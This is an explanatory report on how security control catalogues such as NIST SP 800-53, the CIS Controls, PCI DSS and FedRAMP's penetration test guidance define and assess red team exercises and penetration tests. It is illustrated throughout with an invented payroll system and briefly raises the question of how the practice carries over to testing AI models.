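# Red team exercises in security control standards and their reuse for testing AI systems

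## What are security controls, penetration tests and red team exercises?

A red team exercise is a simulated attack on an organisation, carried out with its permission by people who act as real attackers would. Government agencies, banks and cloud companies use these exercises to find out whether their defences work, and a security standard or law requires some of them to do so. AI companies have since adopted the name and part of the method for testing their models.

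Most of the standards in this report are control catalogues, which are published lists from which organisations select the controls they need. A control is a safeguard that an organisation must have in place, stated as a numbered requirement. It may be technical (disk encryption), physical (a lock on the server room) or administrative (a yearly training course). One of the most widely used catalogues is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce.

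NIST first published SP 800-53 in 2005. The current version, Revision 5, is nearly 500 pages long and sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control and PS for personnel security. The control on penetration testing, CA-8, is in the assessment, authorisation and monitoring family (CA). NIST also amends the text between revisions. Release 5.2.0, from August 2025, dealt with software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), which the agency last updated in July 2026, lists no newer release.

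The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) and a circular from the White House budget office require US federal agencies to use the catalogue. The requirement also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, such as a payroll system. National security systems, such as those for intelligence work or military command, fall outside FISMA's requirements and have their own instructions, which draw on the same controls. NIST only encourages everyone else, from state governments to private firms, to consider using the catalogue.

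### How a control is built

The controls share one layout. Here is an invented one, from a family "XX" that does not exist:

> XX-5 CHANGES TO PAYMENT DETAILS
>
> Control: Confirm each change to a payee's bank details with [Assignment: organisation-defined persons] before the next payment.
>
> Discussion: A thief with a stolen password can redirect a salary without exploiting a software flaw. A confirmation gives the payee a chance to object.
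>
> Control enhancement (1), SEPARATE CHANNEL: Obtain the confirmation by [Selection: telephone; letter; meeting in person].

The first sentence is the control statement, which states the obligation. The discussion explains the purpose and gives advice. Real controls also list related controls and useful references. The square brackets hold organisation-defined parameters, which are blanks that each organisation fills in. In an "assignment" the organisation writes its own value, and in a "selection" it chooses from a fixed list.

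Once an organisation has filled in those blanks, the values become part of the control, and assessors judge the organisation against the completed sentence. One agency might write "the payee" into XX-5. Another might write "any member of the payroll office", which would let a dishonest clerk confirm a change he had made himself. Both could report that they had implemented XX-5. NIST warns that when one system relies on a control that somebody else operates, the same identifier does not guarantee the same protection.

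A control enhancement adds to a control or strengthens it. The one above would be labelled XX-5(1), and an organisation that selects it must also implement XX-5. The number in brackets only distinguishes one enhancement from another and does not indicate strength or priority.

No organisation needs every security control. An agency first separately rates the harm that would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability. CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010) defines three levels: a limited adverse effect is low impact, a serious one is moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one is high. (CNSS, the Committee on National Security Systems, is the US body that issues security rules for national security systems.) The system's overall impact level is the highest of its three ratings, so a system with one moderate rating and two low ones is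 a moderate-impact system. Each impact level has a baseline, the set of controls required by default. Since 2020 the baselines have been published in a separate volume, SP 800-53B. Agencies then tailor the baseline to their circumstances, and groups with similar needs can write an overlay, a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system or use.

All of this produces a list of safeguards that should exist, but it doesn't show whether they work. NIST calls the degree of confidence that they work "assurance". NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* lists three ways to gain it: examination, interviewing and testing. For XX-5, an assessor could examine the payroll office's written procedure, interview a clerk about how she handles a change of bank details, or test the control by changing a bank account number and waiting to see whether anyone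 telephones.

### Three tests of one payroll system

Suppose an agency runs a payroll system with a web portal where employees read their payslips and update their bank details. A server and a salary database sit behind the portal, and a payment file goes to the bank once a month. The agency has adopted XX-5 with its enhancement, and has chosen the telephone. The system has four weaknesses that its managers don't know about. The server lacks a security patch. Anyone can see a colleague's payslip by changing a number in the portal's web address. The help desk resets passwords for any caller who can give a staff number. Nobody reads security alerts at the weekend.

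A vulnerability scan would take a few hours. A program contacts each machine on the network, records which services answer, and compares the results with a list of known flaws. The scan would report the missing patch. It would probably miss the payslip flaw, which is in code the agency wrote itself and so isn't on any list, and it cannot examine a help desk. NIST classes scanning among the techniques that identify potential vulnerabilities, and another safeguard might stop an attacker from reaching the unpatched flaw.

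The same guide places penetration testing in a different group, the techniques that confirm whether a vulnerability is real. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined system within agreed limits. Two testers with a fortnight to test the portal and the server would use the missing patch to get in, then see how far they could go. If they reached the salary database, the agency would know the flaw was serious. The testers would also have a good chance of noticing the payslip flaw, because people try things like changing a number in a web address.

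The two testers would miss some weaknesses because of the limits on the test. If the agreement covers only the portal and the server, they won't telephone the help desk. If the IT staff know about the test, which NIST calls overt testing, it may not reveal that weekend alerts go unread, since people who expect an attack tend to watch for it. Overt tests are cheaper, less risky and more common than covert ones. They also allow a more thorough search, because staff can help the testers and steer them away from anything fragile. In both kinds of test, the testers have only a fortnight, while a criminal can take a year.

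A red team exercise starts from an attacker's goal, in this case stealing a salary, and the team looks for the easiest way to reach it. On a Friday evening, one member calls the help desk, gives a staff number she found in a public document, and obtains a new password. She logs in and replaces the employee's bank account with one the team controls. The system raises an alert on Saturday, but nobody reads it until Monday. The exercise then tests something neither of the other tests would reach, which is whether a payroll clerk calls the employee before payday, as XX-5 requires. If the clerk calls, the theft fails and the agency learns that this control works under attack. If the clerk doesn't call, the exercise ends before the payment file goes out, and the team reports that it could have taken the money. NIST recommends such limits for covert tests because they let the team show that damage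 could occur without causing it.

The red team would not find the missing patch or the payslip flaw, because it would not need either one to get in. NIST says that covert testing does not check every control or identify every vulnerability, and that testers normally get in through the most rudimentary weakness available. Covert testing also costs more, because a team avoiding notice has to work slowly. An agency that paid only for a red team exercise would still have both vulnerabilities, one of which a scan would have found in an afternoon.

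### Teams, rules and attackers

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the "red" in "red team" to military war games and strategic simulations in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Computer security practitioners adopted the colours and the idea that someone should seriously play the enemy.

The official definitions have kept close to that idea. In 2010, CNSS described a red team as a group authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise's security. Its purpose was to improve that security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and "what works for the defenders". The 2022 edition, which NIST's glossary reproduces under *red team*, makes almost no changes except to replace "Information Assurance" with an abbreviation for cybersecurity. The glossary's *red team exercise* entry repeats the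 SP 800-53 definition of the exercise as a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under real-world conditions. Under this definition, the exercise targets the organisation's work, such as paying its staff, and the computers matter because that work depends on them.

Under the same definition, an exercise provides a "comprehensive assessment" of the organisation's security capabilities, but according to the 2008 guide, covert testing leaves many flaws unfound. These statements are consistent only if "comprehensive" refers to the range of things tested (software, staff, procedures and the response to an alarm) rather than to finding every fault in them. Many exercises are covert because defenders who know the date behave differently, but an announced exercise can also meet the definition.

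The defenders are the blue team. In the payroll case, they are the agency's security staff, who do not know they are taking part if the exercise is covert. CNSS also uses the term for specialists who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team arrives. That order makes sense because the customer learns little from paying for a stealthy attack that succeeds through a missing patch.

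An exercise also needs a control team that knows what is going on. Here "control" means running the exercise, not one of the numbered safeguards. American glossaries call the control team the "white team". In the 2015 CNSS wording preserved in NIST's *White Team* entry, it referees the contest, helps set the rules and the measures of success, and makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work. The term can also mean the few people who know about an unannounced exercise in advance and keep it within its limits. At the payroll agency, they would restore the employee's bank details before payday and step in if the blue team spotted the intruder and was about to call the police.

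The rules of engagement set out those limits in a written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. For the payroll exercise, the rules might allow attacks on the portal and calls to the help desk, put the bank's own systems out of bounds, forbid activity in the two days before payday, and require the team to stop once it could redirect a payment. The agreement also authorizes the red team's actions, which may otherwise be identical to a criminal's.

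A team that imitates an attacker has to decide which attacker to imitate. A threat model states who would attack and with what goals, access, skill and resources. For example, a criminal gang abroad that wants money starts with no access, while a resentful payroll clerk starts with a valid login and knows which checks his colleagues skip. They would go about the theft differently, so an exercise modelled on the gang reveals little about the threat from the clerk. NIST similarly distinguishes external testing, which begins outside the organisation's perimeter, from internal testing, which gives the testers an insider's starting position. When an organisation wants both, the external test usually comes first, so that the testers do not carry inside knowledge into it. To imitate a particular adversary, the organisation has to gather data on how that adversary behaves.

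Security professionals record such behaviour as tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting a first foothold. A technique is a general way of doing it, such as a deceptive email, and a procedure is the specific form that one group has used. The shared list is MITRE ATT&CK, a free public knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, which groups techniques seen in real intrusions by the tactics they serve and numbers each one. A red team can build its plan from the techniques that ATT&CK attributes to a known group, and the blue team can afterwards use the same numbers to mark which techniques it detected. NIST also draws partly on what it knows of adversaries' TTPs when it develops new controls for its catalogue.

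Security controls, penetration tests and red team exercises all assume an organisation with a mission to disrupt, staff who may or may not notice an attack, and an intruder who has a goal and must get past people as well as machines. A trained AI model alone is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. It has no staff to get past and no operations to disrupt, and an attack on it may consist of typing a paragraph. CSET notes that security vocabulary does not map neatly onto such a system, and that testers have yet to settle what it means to "break" a model or what counts as a vulnerability in one. This raises the question of how much of the practice defined for networks and organisations carries over when a standard, a law or a company calls for "red teaming" of an AI model.

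## What do control catalogues require of a red team exercise?

SP 800-53 covers red team exercises in control enhancement CA-8(2), whose binding part is one sentence long. An enhancement can only be used with its base control, so an organization that adopts CA-8(2) must also meet CA-8, "Penetration testing".

### The base control

CA-8 requires only that an organisation conduct penetration testing, and it leaves blank how often and on which systems or system components. The much longer discussion that follows covers nearly everything a tester would recognise as good practice, but it is not binding, and NIST (2020) lets organisations use it "as needed".

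NIST expects testers to have demonstrable skills and experience, to go beyond an automated scan, and to try to duplicate what adversaries would do, within limits of time, resources and skill. In its standard method, testers analyse the system with full knowledge of how it works, identify potential vulnerabilities from that analysis, and then test which ones an attacker could exploit. At the payroll agency, they would read the portal's source code, notice that the portal never checks whose payslip a user has asked for, and ask for somebody else's. A thief would have to discover the same flaw by trial and error. The method is therefore good at finding flaws but poor at showing how long a real intruder would need, or whether anybody would notice.

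NIST's discussion of CA-8 also covers the rules of engagement. All parties agree to them before testing starts, and the organisation matches them to the tools, techniques and procedures it expects adversaries to use. For example, if thieves are likely to phone the help desk, rules that forbid phone calls would exclude a likely attack. Testers may also see information that the law protects, such as salaries, so the rules or a contract can set out how they must handle it. These statements are part of the discussion and are not requirements of the control, although NIST's use of the present tense makes them read like obligations. An agency that sent in testers without written rules would therefore not breach CA-8, but it would take a serious legal risk.

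### The three enhancements

CA-8(1) requires the organisation to employ an independent agent or team for its penetration tests. NIST uses "independent" to mean impartial, with no actual or perceived conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system being tested. The payroll portal's developers and administrators therefore could not test it. Testers from another part of the agency might qualify, because NIST accepts independent internal assessors as well as outside contractors. Where CA-8(1) does not apply, the agency uses its own risk assessment to decide how independent the testers need to be.

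CA-8(2), the red team enhancement, says that the organisation must use red team exercises "to simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational systems" and must follow the applicable rules of engagement, which are only advice for a penetration test. It leaves one blank for the exercises themselves, so each organisation decides what its exercises consist of. It sets no minimum length, specifies no type of attacker, and does not require secrecy, live systems, outside testers or a written report.

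In its discussion of CA-8(2), NIST describes, but does not require, a more ambitious exercise in which the simulated adversary targets the organisation's mission and business functions. The team may attack hardware and software. It may also deceive people by email, by telephone or in conversation, or look over someone's shoulder to read a screen or a password ("shoulder surfing"). NIST adds that exercises work best when the team knows adversaries' current methods, and that they can reflect real-world conditions, while penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory. The organisation can use the results to train staff and judge its controls.

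The statement concerns attempts to compromise systems, whereas the discussion concerns attempts to compromise the work those systems support. The payroll agency could therefore satisfy the statement with an attempt to break into its server, without testing whether a clerk telephones an employee before paying into a new account.

The catalogue's general rules fill some of the gaps. Values that an organisation sets in a base control also apply to its enhancements, so an agency that has chosen yearly tests under CA-8 has also chosen a frequency for its red team exercises. The list of systems to test carries over too, but it suits a red team less well, since the team may get in through a help desk that is not on it. An organisation may also use a control several times with different values. For example, the agency could base one exercise on a criminal gang and another on a resentful clerk.

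The duty to respond to what the testers find comes from other controls in the catalogue, chiefly RA-7, and not from CA-8 or its enhancements. RA-7 requires an organisation to respond to assessment findings in line with its own risk tolerance, which sometimes means accepting the risk and changing nothing.

CA-8(3) extends penetration testing to buildings. Testers try to get past the controls at physical access points, for instance by following an employee through a badge-controlled door. The organisation sets the frequency of the attempts and decides whether to announce them. Revision 4 of the catalogue, from 2013, listed this test as PE-3(6), in the physical protection family, and required the attempts to be unannounced.

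### Changes between versions

Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the catalogue, reports no significant changes to CA-8 since Revision 4, which is true of the base control but not of CA-8(2). In Revision 4, CA-8(2) had two blanks for the organisation to fill in, one for the exercises and one for the rules of engagement, as the text reproduced in Unified Compliance's collection of red team clauses shows. Revision 5 refers instead to "applicable" rules of engagement, which allows for rules written by somebody else, such as a department-wide policy or a cloud provider's terms. The older wording gave an assessor a definite text to check because it made the organisation's own rules part of the control, whereas an assessor today first has to work out which rules apply. Canada's ITSG-33 catalogue adopted the older wording and still has both blanks, as myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration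 Testing* shows.

Later releases have not changed the substance. In release 5.1.1, from November 2023, NIST added zeros to the identifiers, so newer documents call the enhancement CA-08(02). NIST's list of changes for release 5.2.0 includes neither CA-8 nor any of its enhancements, and the release did not alter the baselines.

### Which systems need the tests

In SP 800-53B, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, CA-8 and CA-8(1) are in the high baseline only. CA-8(2), the enhancement for red team exercises, and CA-8(3) are in no baseline, including the separate privacy baseline, which applies at every impact level. An online rendering of NIST's data, *CA - Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, lists four items from this family that only high-impact systems need: CA-8, CA-8(1), CA-3(6) on data transfers and CA-2(2) on specialised assessments. The high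 baseline omits red team exercises even though it contains 370 controls and enhancements, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*.

If an agency rates its payroll system as moderate-impact, its baseline includes vulnerability scanning (under RA-5) but no penetration test. If it rates the system as high-impact, it must add an independent penetration test and CA-2(2), which requires it to select one or more specialised assessments from a list and decide whether to announce them. The list includes malicious user testing and insider threat assessment, which are fairly close to a red team's work, but it also includes vulnerability scanning, so the agency can meet CA-2(2) with a scan.

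In Revision 4, NIST stated that its baselines did not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long period), and left organisations to add controls for these themselves. Scans are a poor way to test defences against such attackers, but a red team can imitate them, which may explain why the exercise is optional.

An agency can add CA-8(2) when it tailors its baseline, and an overlay can add it for a whole class of systems. An outside authority can also require it. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, did so in its moderate and high baselines for Revision 5.

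### What an assessor checks

The assessment procedures are in a companion volume, SP 800-53A, whose current revision dates from January 2022 (NIST, 2022). Each procedure rewrites the control as a statement, and the assessor determines whether it is true. For CA-8, the statement is that the organisation conducts penetration testing on the systems and at the frequency it has defined.

NIST lists possible evidence under the three methods of examining, interviewing and testing. For CA-8, the assessor can examine the organisation's policy and procedures, its assessment plan, the penetration test report and the system security plan. The assessor can also interview the people responsible for control assessments, those responsible for security and privacy, and the system and network administrators. Assessors do not repeat the penetration test, and the entry for testing lists only "Mechanisms supporting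 penetration testing", which might mean the software that schedules tests or stores their results.

For CA-8(1), the evidence is almost the same, and the assessor determines whether the organisation employs an independent agent or team. Neither procedure covers how hard the testers tried or what they found. A report listing forty serious flaws is as acceptable as one listing none, since both prove that a test took place. This makes some sense, because CA-8 requires organisations to look for flaws, and other controls deal with the flaws themselves. But it also means that a test counts as evidence even if it found nothing because the testers were lazy.

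Under the procedure for CA-8(2), the assessor determines whether the organisation has defined its red team exercises and whether it uses them to simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise its systems under the applicable rules of engagement. The natural evidence is the rules of engagement and the results of the exercises.

### One blank, filled in twice

The effect of that blank is easiest to see with two values for the same payroll system. Here is a weak one:

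An organisation might run one exercise a year, on a date announced to staff, in which two members of the IT department send the payroll office a deceptive email and count how many people type a password into a copy of the portal's login page.

And a strong one:

> Once a year, a contracted team with no prior access carries out an unannounced exercise that lasts six weeks, including weekends. The team uses the recorded techniques of a gang known to divert salaries, and tries to redirect one employee's pay. It may attack the live portal, the help desk and the payroll office. Afterwards, the team repeats every step that the security staff failed to detect, this time with the staff watching.

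Assume that the agency carries out each exercise as written. An assessor could then reach these findings:

| Question for the assessor | Weak value | Strong value |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agency defined its exercises? | Yes, in the system security plan | Yes, in the system security plan |
| Did the exercise take place as defined? | Yes: the email and the tally are on file | Yes: the team's report and logs are on file |
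| Did it simulate an adversary's attempt to compromise a system? | Yes: thieves often begin by stealing a password | Yes: the team attempted the whole theft |
| Did it follow the applicable rules of engagement? | Yes: one page, signed by the head of IT | Yes: twenty pages, signed by the agency and the contractor |

Both the weak and the strong exercise could pass. The weak exercise measures how many people in one office fell for one email on a day when they expected it. It cannot reveal that the help desk gives new passwords to strangers or that nobody reads alerts at the weekend, while the strong exercise has a good chance of revealing both.

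A demanding exercise is also easier to fail. An agency that promises six weeks and stops after four fails the control, even though an agency that promises only an email passes by sending one. A manager who mainly wants a clean assessment therefore has a reason to promise little. Every blank in the catalogue creates this incentive, but the blank in CA-8(2) covers almost everything the control requires.

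An assessor has some grounds for objecting to the weak value, because a single email is hardly the "comprehensive assessment" in NIST's definition of a red team exercise. The agency could reply that NIST lists email among the forms an attack may take, and that the definition sets no threshold. The assessor has a stronger argument in SP 800-53A, whose appendix on penetration testing advises organisations to define which threat source the testers will simulate and how much effort they will spend, but this advice is not a requirement.

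NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls* (2021), the announcement of the draft procedures, states that control assessments "are not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results. They should establish whether controls produce the desired outcome, and they indicate how well the organisation manages risk. An assessor could write that the email exercise tested very little, but the formal finding for each determination is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and it could easily be "satisfied" despite that criticism.

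It is better to catch a weak exercise before the assessment, when the authorising official (the senior manager who decides whether the system may operate) reviews the system's security plan. Accepting the plan means agreeing to the controls in it, so the official can send a weak exercise back, provided they know enough about red teaming to recognise one. Alternatively, someone with authority over the organisation can set the parameter that defines the exercise. NIST lists laws, directives, policies and standards among the sources of parameter values, and a value from one of these takes the decision away from the manager who has an interest in keeping the exercise small.

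### Related controls and other catalogues

Other controls in SP 800-53 sound similar but have different requirements. Under SA-11(5), an organisation requires the developer of a system to carry out penetration testing, and defines its breadth, depth and constraints. This testing can find the payslip flaw before the agency installs the portal, but it cannot test the agency's help desk, because the developer has no contact with it. RA-10, on threat hunting, requires an organisation to search its systems for intruders who have got past its defences. NIST lists it as related to CA-8, and a hunting team might well discover a red team at work, but RA-10 involves no simulated attack. No baseline includes either control.

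Penetration testing is also a standard requirement outside SP 800-53. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 CA-8* maps the penetration testing control to 116 controls in 61 other frameworks. The mapping shows only that these controls share a subject, and they differ considerably in how much they leave to the organisation. The table compares four well-known frameworks with CA-8(2). SP 800-172 is NIST's set of extra requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for businesses that handle card data. ISO/IEC 27002 is the international guide to security controls. The CIS Controls are a shorter, prioritised catalogue from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit.

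| Text | What it asks for | How often | Red team exercise required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, CA-8(2) | Red team exercises that the organisation defines | The organisation decides, through CA-8 | Yes, if the enhancement is selected |
| SP 800-172 (2021), 3.12.1e | Penetration testing with automated scanning tools and ad hoc tests by experts | The organisation decides | No |
| PCI DSS 4.0, 11.4 | Internal and external penetration tests, repairs and retests | At least every 12 months, and after significant changes | No |
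| ISO/IEC 27002 (2022), 8.8 and 8.29 | Guidance that recommends penetration tests | No fixed interval | No |
| CIS Controls 7.1, 20.3 | Red team exercises | "Periodic" | Yes, for the most demanding of three groups |
| CIS Controls 8, 18.2 and 18.5 | External and internal penetration tests | At least once a year | No |

PCI DSS specifies several things that NIST leaves open. Requirement 11.4 sets a minimum frequency for testing card systems and requires tests from both inside and outside the network. A business must define a methodology that covers the whole boundary of the card data environment, use organisationally independent testers, correct the exploitable vulnerabilities they find, and then test again. An assessor can therefore hold every business to the same minimum standard. But the requirement covers only the card data environment and its vulnerabilities. It does not require a business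 to find out whether its staff would notice an attack or how they would respond.

ISO/IEC 27002 is the least demanding of the group because it is a guide and uses "should" for its controls. Organisations that want a certificate are audited against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which lists the same controls in an annex and lets organisations omit a control if they can justify it. An auditor may reasonably ask a bank why it never tests its systems, but the standard does not require the bank to hold a red team exercise.

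SP 800-172 requires penetration testing, at a frequency the organisation chooses, rather than a red team exercise. This is surprising because NIST wrote it for information that attracts advanced persistent threats, which its ordinary baselines in Revision 4 did not address. The required combination of scanning tools and ad hoc expert tests is a search for flaws, and a contractor can carry it out without imitating any particular adversary.

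Version 7.1 of the CIS Controls, from 2019, went further than any of these by including the exercise's purpose in the requirement. *20.3: Perform Periodic Red Team Exercises* calls for testing an organisation's readiness to identify and stop attacks or to respond quickly and effectively. This is closer to the idea of a red team exercise than the statement of CA-8(2), which covers only attempts to compromise systems. CIS applied 20.3 only to Implementation Group 3, for organisations with security specialists and sensitive data, and made it depend on an established penetration testing programme. The overview of Control 20 compares penetration tests with red team exercises, and describes the exercises as covering the full range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences.

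CIS 20.3 required exercises that test readiness, but CIS measured only whether the exercises were scheduled and held. An assessor reads the penetration testing policy to see whether it specifies periodic exercises, notes the interval, and asks security staff when the last exercise took place. An organisation that holds an exercise on schedule does well even if its defenders detected nothing. The assessment of CA-8(2) has the same weakness, but it is harder to excuse in 20.3 because the requirement names an outcome that an assessor could have measured.

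CIS removed the requirement in version 8, published in 2021. Penetration testing became Control 18, whose five safeguards cover setting up a programme, external tests, fixing the problems found, checking that security measures work, and internal tests. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-D* matches safeguards 18.1, 18.2 and 18.5 to NIST's guidance on penetration testing. Control 18 requires both external and internal tests at least once a year, whereas 20.3 required only "periodic" exercises.

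The US Department of Defense made a similar change in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which its contractors need. The first version, from 2020, required contractors at the second-highest level to perform red teaming periodically to validate their defensive capabilities (practice CA.4.227). The department then simplified the scheme, dropped that practice and built the top level from SP 800-172. Contractors at that level must now conduct penetration testing at least once a year, or when they make significant security changes to a system. Among these catalogues, CA-8(2) is now the only requirement for a red team exercise, and it binds only the organisations that select it or have an authority that imposes it.

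## How does a certification programme turn the control into a test plan?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is one authority that imposes CA-8(2). It lets many federal agencies rely on a single assessment of a cloud service. Because it deals only with cloud services, FedRAMP can name particular attacks where NIST has to leave blanks, and it did so in 2022. In June 2026 it replaced most of that detail with general rules that leave the choices to the provider.

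### Who tests and who approves

Under FedRAMP's *Penetration Test Guidance* (2022), the provider hires an accredited outside firm, the assessor, to carry out the test. The assessor drafts a test plan and rules of engagement from information the provider supplies, and the authorising official approves the rules before testing starts. The assessor's team leader must hold a recognised penetration testing credential. The first test must take place within the six months before the assessor submits its report, and further tests follow at least every 12 months.

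The provider pays the firm that tests it, so the assessor has a commercial reason to be lenient. FedRAMP's main safeguard was a fixed list of attacks. The test plan had to cover each attack or explain why it was left out, and the authorising official had to approve any departure from the mandatory ones. The assessor could record an untested attack as a high-risk finding, and arguing about it would delay the certification. FedRAMP also encouraged providers to report tests that seemed too severe for the service.

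FedRAMP added red team exercises a year later, when its baselines built on Revision 5 of SP 800-53 took effect on 30 May 2023 (FedRAMP, 2023). The Moderate and High baselines included the exercises as CA-8(2). New applicants had to have all the new controls tested before they applied, while certified providers phased them in through their yearly assessments. Schellman, an assessment firm, described the result as an annual exercise in addition to the penetration test. It warned that this could considerably lengthen assessments and reported that FedRAMP was still developing guidance for the exercises.

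FedRAMP did not fill in NIST's blank, which would have specified what a red team exercise had to contain. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)*, a vendor's copy of the baseline entry, shows the blank still empty and refers readers to the *Penetration Test Guidance*. That guidance was eleven months older than the new baselines and does not use the term "red team".

CA-8(2) also does not require outside testers, so a provider could use its own red team and have the assessor review the exercise's rules, logs and results. An in-house team costs less and knows the company well. But the logs record only what the team tried, so the assessor cannot easily tell from them which attacks the team avoided to spare its colleagues.

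### The attackers and their starting points

FedRAMP grouped its threat models by where the attack begins. Some attackers start on the internet with no access and target the network, the application, the staff's email or the building. Others start inside the provider's corporate network, such as a disloyal employee or a thief with a lost laptop. The last group starts inside the certified system, such as a customer who abuses a legitimate service.

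These models cover access well but contain little about the attacker's goals, skill or resources. A few of them, such as "weak permissions and access control", describe a weakness that any attacker could use. An assessor could follow the whole list without deciding whether to imitate an amateur or a foreign intelligence service.

FedRAMP then used MITRE ATT&CK to describe how far the attack should go. It listed all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time for company networks, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and 14 more for mobile devices. The goal was to achieve them all, though FedRAMP conceded that this was not feasible for every service. The provider and the assessor chose the relevant tactics, the assessor explained the choice, and the official could ask for more tests if common tactics were missing. Because the list names only tactics, it ensures that a test covers the stages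 of an attack but does not tie the test to the methods of any known group of attackers.

The six mandatory attack vectors are more specific. Suppose the payroll agency now rents its portal from a cloud provider that also serves other agencies. The last column gives invented examples of what each vector might reveal.

| Attack vector | Where the assessor starts | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
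| External to corporate | Emails to the provider's system administrators and to managers who influence them | An administrator who types her password into a false login page |
| External to target system | The public internet, with a list of every exposed address | The server that lacks a security patch |
| Tenant to management system | A customer account with the highest privileges a customer can hold | A route from the payroll settings into the provider's own administration tools |
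| Tenant to tenant | One of two customer accounts set up for the test | Another agency's payslips, reached by changing a number in the web address |
| Mobile application to target system | The payslip app on an ordinary phone | A secret key in the app that opens the server |
| Client-side application to target system | Software that customers must install on their own machines | An update program that accepts files from anyone |

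The two tenant vectors address a risk particular to cloud services, where strangers share one system. FedRAMP wanted testers to run the tenant attacks in the production environment, because development copies are rarely identical to it. This is stricter than NIST's view that a penetration test may take place mainly in a laboratory.

Even so, a test of the six vectors would miss most of the salary theft described earlier. The only social engineering they require is by email, so testers don't have to try deceiving the help desk by telephone. The test doesn't have to cover the agency clerk who should call an employee before paying into a new account, because the clerk works outside the system that the provider submits for certification. A provider can also leave out lower layers, such as rented servers, that already hold their own FedRAMP authorisation. The test therefore covers one supplier's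 part of the payroll, and nobody involved is responsible for checking whether the right people get paid.

### What the rules of engagement and the report contain

FedRAMP required assessors to base their rules of engagement on the template in Appendix B of SP 800-115, NIST's 2008 testing guide. The template is general enough to use for a small office network, and FedRAMP added what a cloud assessment needs.

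| Subject | NIST's template | FedRAMP's 2022 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Systems the testers may attack, and a list of those they may not | Address ranges, devices and software, with a reason for each omitted attack vector |
| People | Testers, managers and their contact details | A technical contact and a backup for each subsystem or application |
| Timing | Dates and hours of testing | Start, end and content of each test period |
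| Equipment | The testers' machines, and how to tell them from an intruder's | The investigative tools |
| Deception | Procedures for non-technical tests | Acceptable pretexts, worked out before anyone signs |
| Emergencies | When to halt, whom to call and how to resume | The chain of communication if an incident needs a response |
| Data | How to collect, store, send and destroy it | How to send and store evidence |
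| Approval | Signatures of the test leader and senior management | Approval by the authorising official |

NIST's template deals with several practical problems. Testers who enter a building need a signed form to show to guards or the police. The rules should state whether testers may install or change files, and what happens to those files afterwards. They should also cover a real attack during the test, when security staff may mistake the intruder for a tester.

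FedRAMP added a requirement that testers tell the provider's senior security staff and the authorising official about any critical, high-impact vulnerability as soon as they discover it. This makes sense when testing a live system, because a criminal could find the same flaw the next day, but it would spoil a covert exercise if the report also reached the defenders.

The final report covers the scope, the attack vectors and threat models, the timeline, each test with its result, and the findings with evidence and a risk rating. It also describes "access paths", the chains of weaknesses that together let an attacker do harm. Two minor flaws can form a serious path that a list of separate ratings would not show. FedRAMP did not require a section on whether the provider's staff noticed the testing. It said only that a penetration test "may" evaluate the ability to detect and respond to incidents.

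### Testing with the defences switched off

For two of the mandatory attack vectors, FedRAMP told providers to let the testers past their defences. For the phishing test, the provider puts the assessor's emails on an allow list so they reach staff unaltered and without a warning. For attacks from the internet, the provider gives the assessor every exposed address and bypasses all blocking devices, such as the web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests.

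FedRAMP explained that the emails measure "user compliance, not email security". Each message names its recipient and links to a false login page, and the assessor records who opens it, who follows the link and who submits a password. Any data submitted counts as a failure, even if it is made up. The page then reveals the deception and explains how to spot future attempts. The assessor destroys the captured passwords and reports the roles of those who failed but not their names.

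The main reason to bypass the blocking devices is that testers have limited time. Suppose that the firewall cuts off anyone who requests 50 payslips in a minute. A tester with two weeks might trigger it on the first morning and spend the rest of the day dealing with the block, while a patient thief requests one payslip an hour and never triggers it. With the firewall bypassed, the tester finds the flaw in the portal and the provider can repair it. The repair still protects the payslips if somebody later misconfigures the firewall.

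The drawback is that the results no longer indicate how likely a real attack is to succeed. In an invented example, one provider's mail filter stops 95 of every 100 phishing emails, and 20 per cent of the staff who see one give up a password. A second provider has no filter, but only 5 per cent of its staff are fooled. FedRAMP's test would score them at 20 per cent and 5 per cent. If a criminal sent 100 emails to each, the first would lose one password on average (five emails delivered, a fifth of them successful) and the second would lose five. The first provider has the worse score but is safer against this criminal. It would lose 20 passwords to a criminal who had learned to get round the filter.

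The score can also overstate how often people fail. Some security products open every link in an email to check it, and FedRAMP had assessors count those automatic clicks in the totals, reasoning that the provider should have turned the products off.

A red team exercise that tests detection has to leave the defences on. It can show that a filter stopped an email, or that an intruder spent three weeks inside before anyone noticed. But if the filter stops the team's only email, the provider learns nothing about how its staff would have responded, and if the firewall hides the payslip flaw, the team misses it and the flaw remains. A provider that wants to know both how well its defences work and what weaknesses lie behind them has to test once with the defences on and once with them off.

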